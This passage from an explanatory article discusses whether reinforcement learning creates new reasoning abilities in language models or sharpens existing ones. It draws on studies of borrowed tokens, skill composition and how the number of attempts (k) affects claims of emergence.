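| Base model, with borrowed tokens | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The second row shows elicitation in its simplest form. The trained model begins nearly every answer with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same, without changing its weights, produced a third of the improvement from training.

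The third row is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as a few decisions, but 4 per cent of an average answer of 6,217 tokens is about 250. The base model could carry out the steps between these decisions, so it had most of what it needed. But choosing well 250 times may be the ability in question, since a student who knows every rule of algebra will still fail an exam if they cannot tell which one to apply next. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules, to imitate the trained model's style, did not reproduce the benefit of the later borrowed tokens. A sampling method that favours the answers the base model already finds most probable helped on an easier benchmark but brought no consistent gain on AIME.

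The mixture also solved 67.5 per cent of the problems when given 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that training narrows the range of answers a model tries. It also suggests that higher accuracy doesn't require this narrowing.

### Combining known skills

A model could gain an ability by learning to combine steps it already knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with functions that transform strings of letters. For example, a model that can reverse a string and double each letter must apply one function to the result of the other to turn "abc" into "ccbbaa". Yuan and colleagues report that models learned such combinations through reinforcement learning, and they regard this as a new skill.

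Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result in a setting where they controlled what the model had learned beforehand. They replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols and set problems in arithmetic modulo 11. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others the starting number. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters first learned from examples to work forwards, backwards, or either way at random. They then trained it on longer problems with reinforcement learning.

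| Strategies in the examples | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model whose examples showed both strategies improved mostly by learning which one suited which problem. No model developed a strategy that was missing from its examples, but practice did improve one that was present. The model that only worked backwards went from 39 to 96 per cent on problems that required finding the starting number.

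Krishnamurthy and colleagues then joined several problems into a chain, so that each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five if the examples had included chains of two, but brought no improvement if they had included only single problems. They note that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding. One possible reason is that Krishnamurthy and colleagues' practice problems began at three parts. A model that has never seen a chain may fail every attempt at one that long, and then it gets no signal to learn from.

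Studies with more varied problems also disagree about how far composition goes.

- *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on separate mathematical skills, but these did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. Practice on greatest common divisors and on the roots of polynomials brought no improvement on problems that needed both. Where a problem called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.
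- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which a model must reach a target number by combining given numbers. Training generalised to more numbers and to unfamiliar forms of expression. Models mastered balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) before nested ones such as 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)), an order that theories which only count the number of skills would not predict.
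- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of joined problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-parameter model solved 78 instead of 58.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, whereas practice on separate skills may not be enough for combining them.

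The *Composition-RL* figures show that combining can be trained, but a model that already solves 40 per cent of the chains has the ability. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that reinforcement learning improves sub-tasks the model can already solve, and so builds long solutions that the base model did not have. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right with probability 0.4. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem about once in 9,500 attempts, and has less than a 3 per cent chance of solving it in 256 attempts. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model solves the whole problem 35 per cent of the time. A test with 256 attempts would probably record a new ability, although the base model could already do each step some of the time.

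### When an ability counts as absent

Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability doesn't specify how many attempts a smaller model gets before it counts as lacking the ability. Suppose four models of increasing size solve a problem on 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent of attempts. With one attempt each, all four will probably fail. Over 100 attempts, their chances of solving it at least once are about 1, 10, 63 and almost 100 per cent, so the ability seems to appear at the third model even though the models themselves haven't changed. Zhao's definition of an observable can accommodate this, since pass@1 and pass@100 are different scoring rules, but anyone claiming emergence then has to specify k, the number of attempts, along with the prompt and any further training.

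No natural value of k marks the boundary. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution. For a solution of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that would take around 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. They chose their own limits, about 100 to 1,000 attempts, for practical reasons. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher using these limits would usually conclude that training had created the ability, while one using a limit of 100,000 would conclude that it had not.

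The benefit of extra attempts depends on whether right answers can be recognised. A programmer with a good set of tests can sample 100 programs and keep one that passes. Without a checker, people usually take the most common answer, which fails when the right answer is rare. According to DeepSeek-AI, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent with a single answer per problem.
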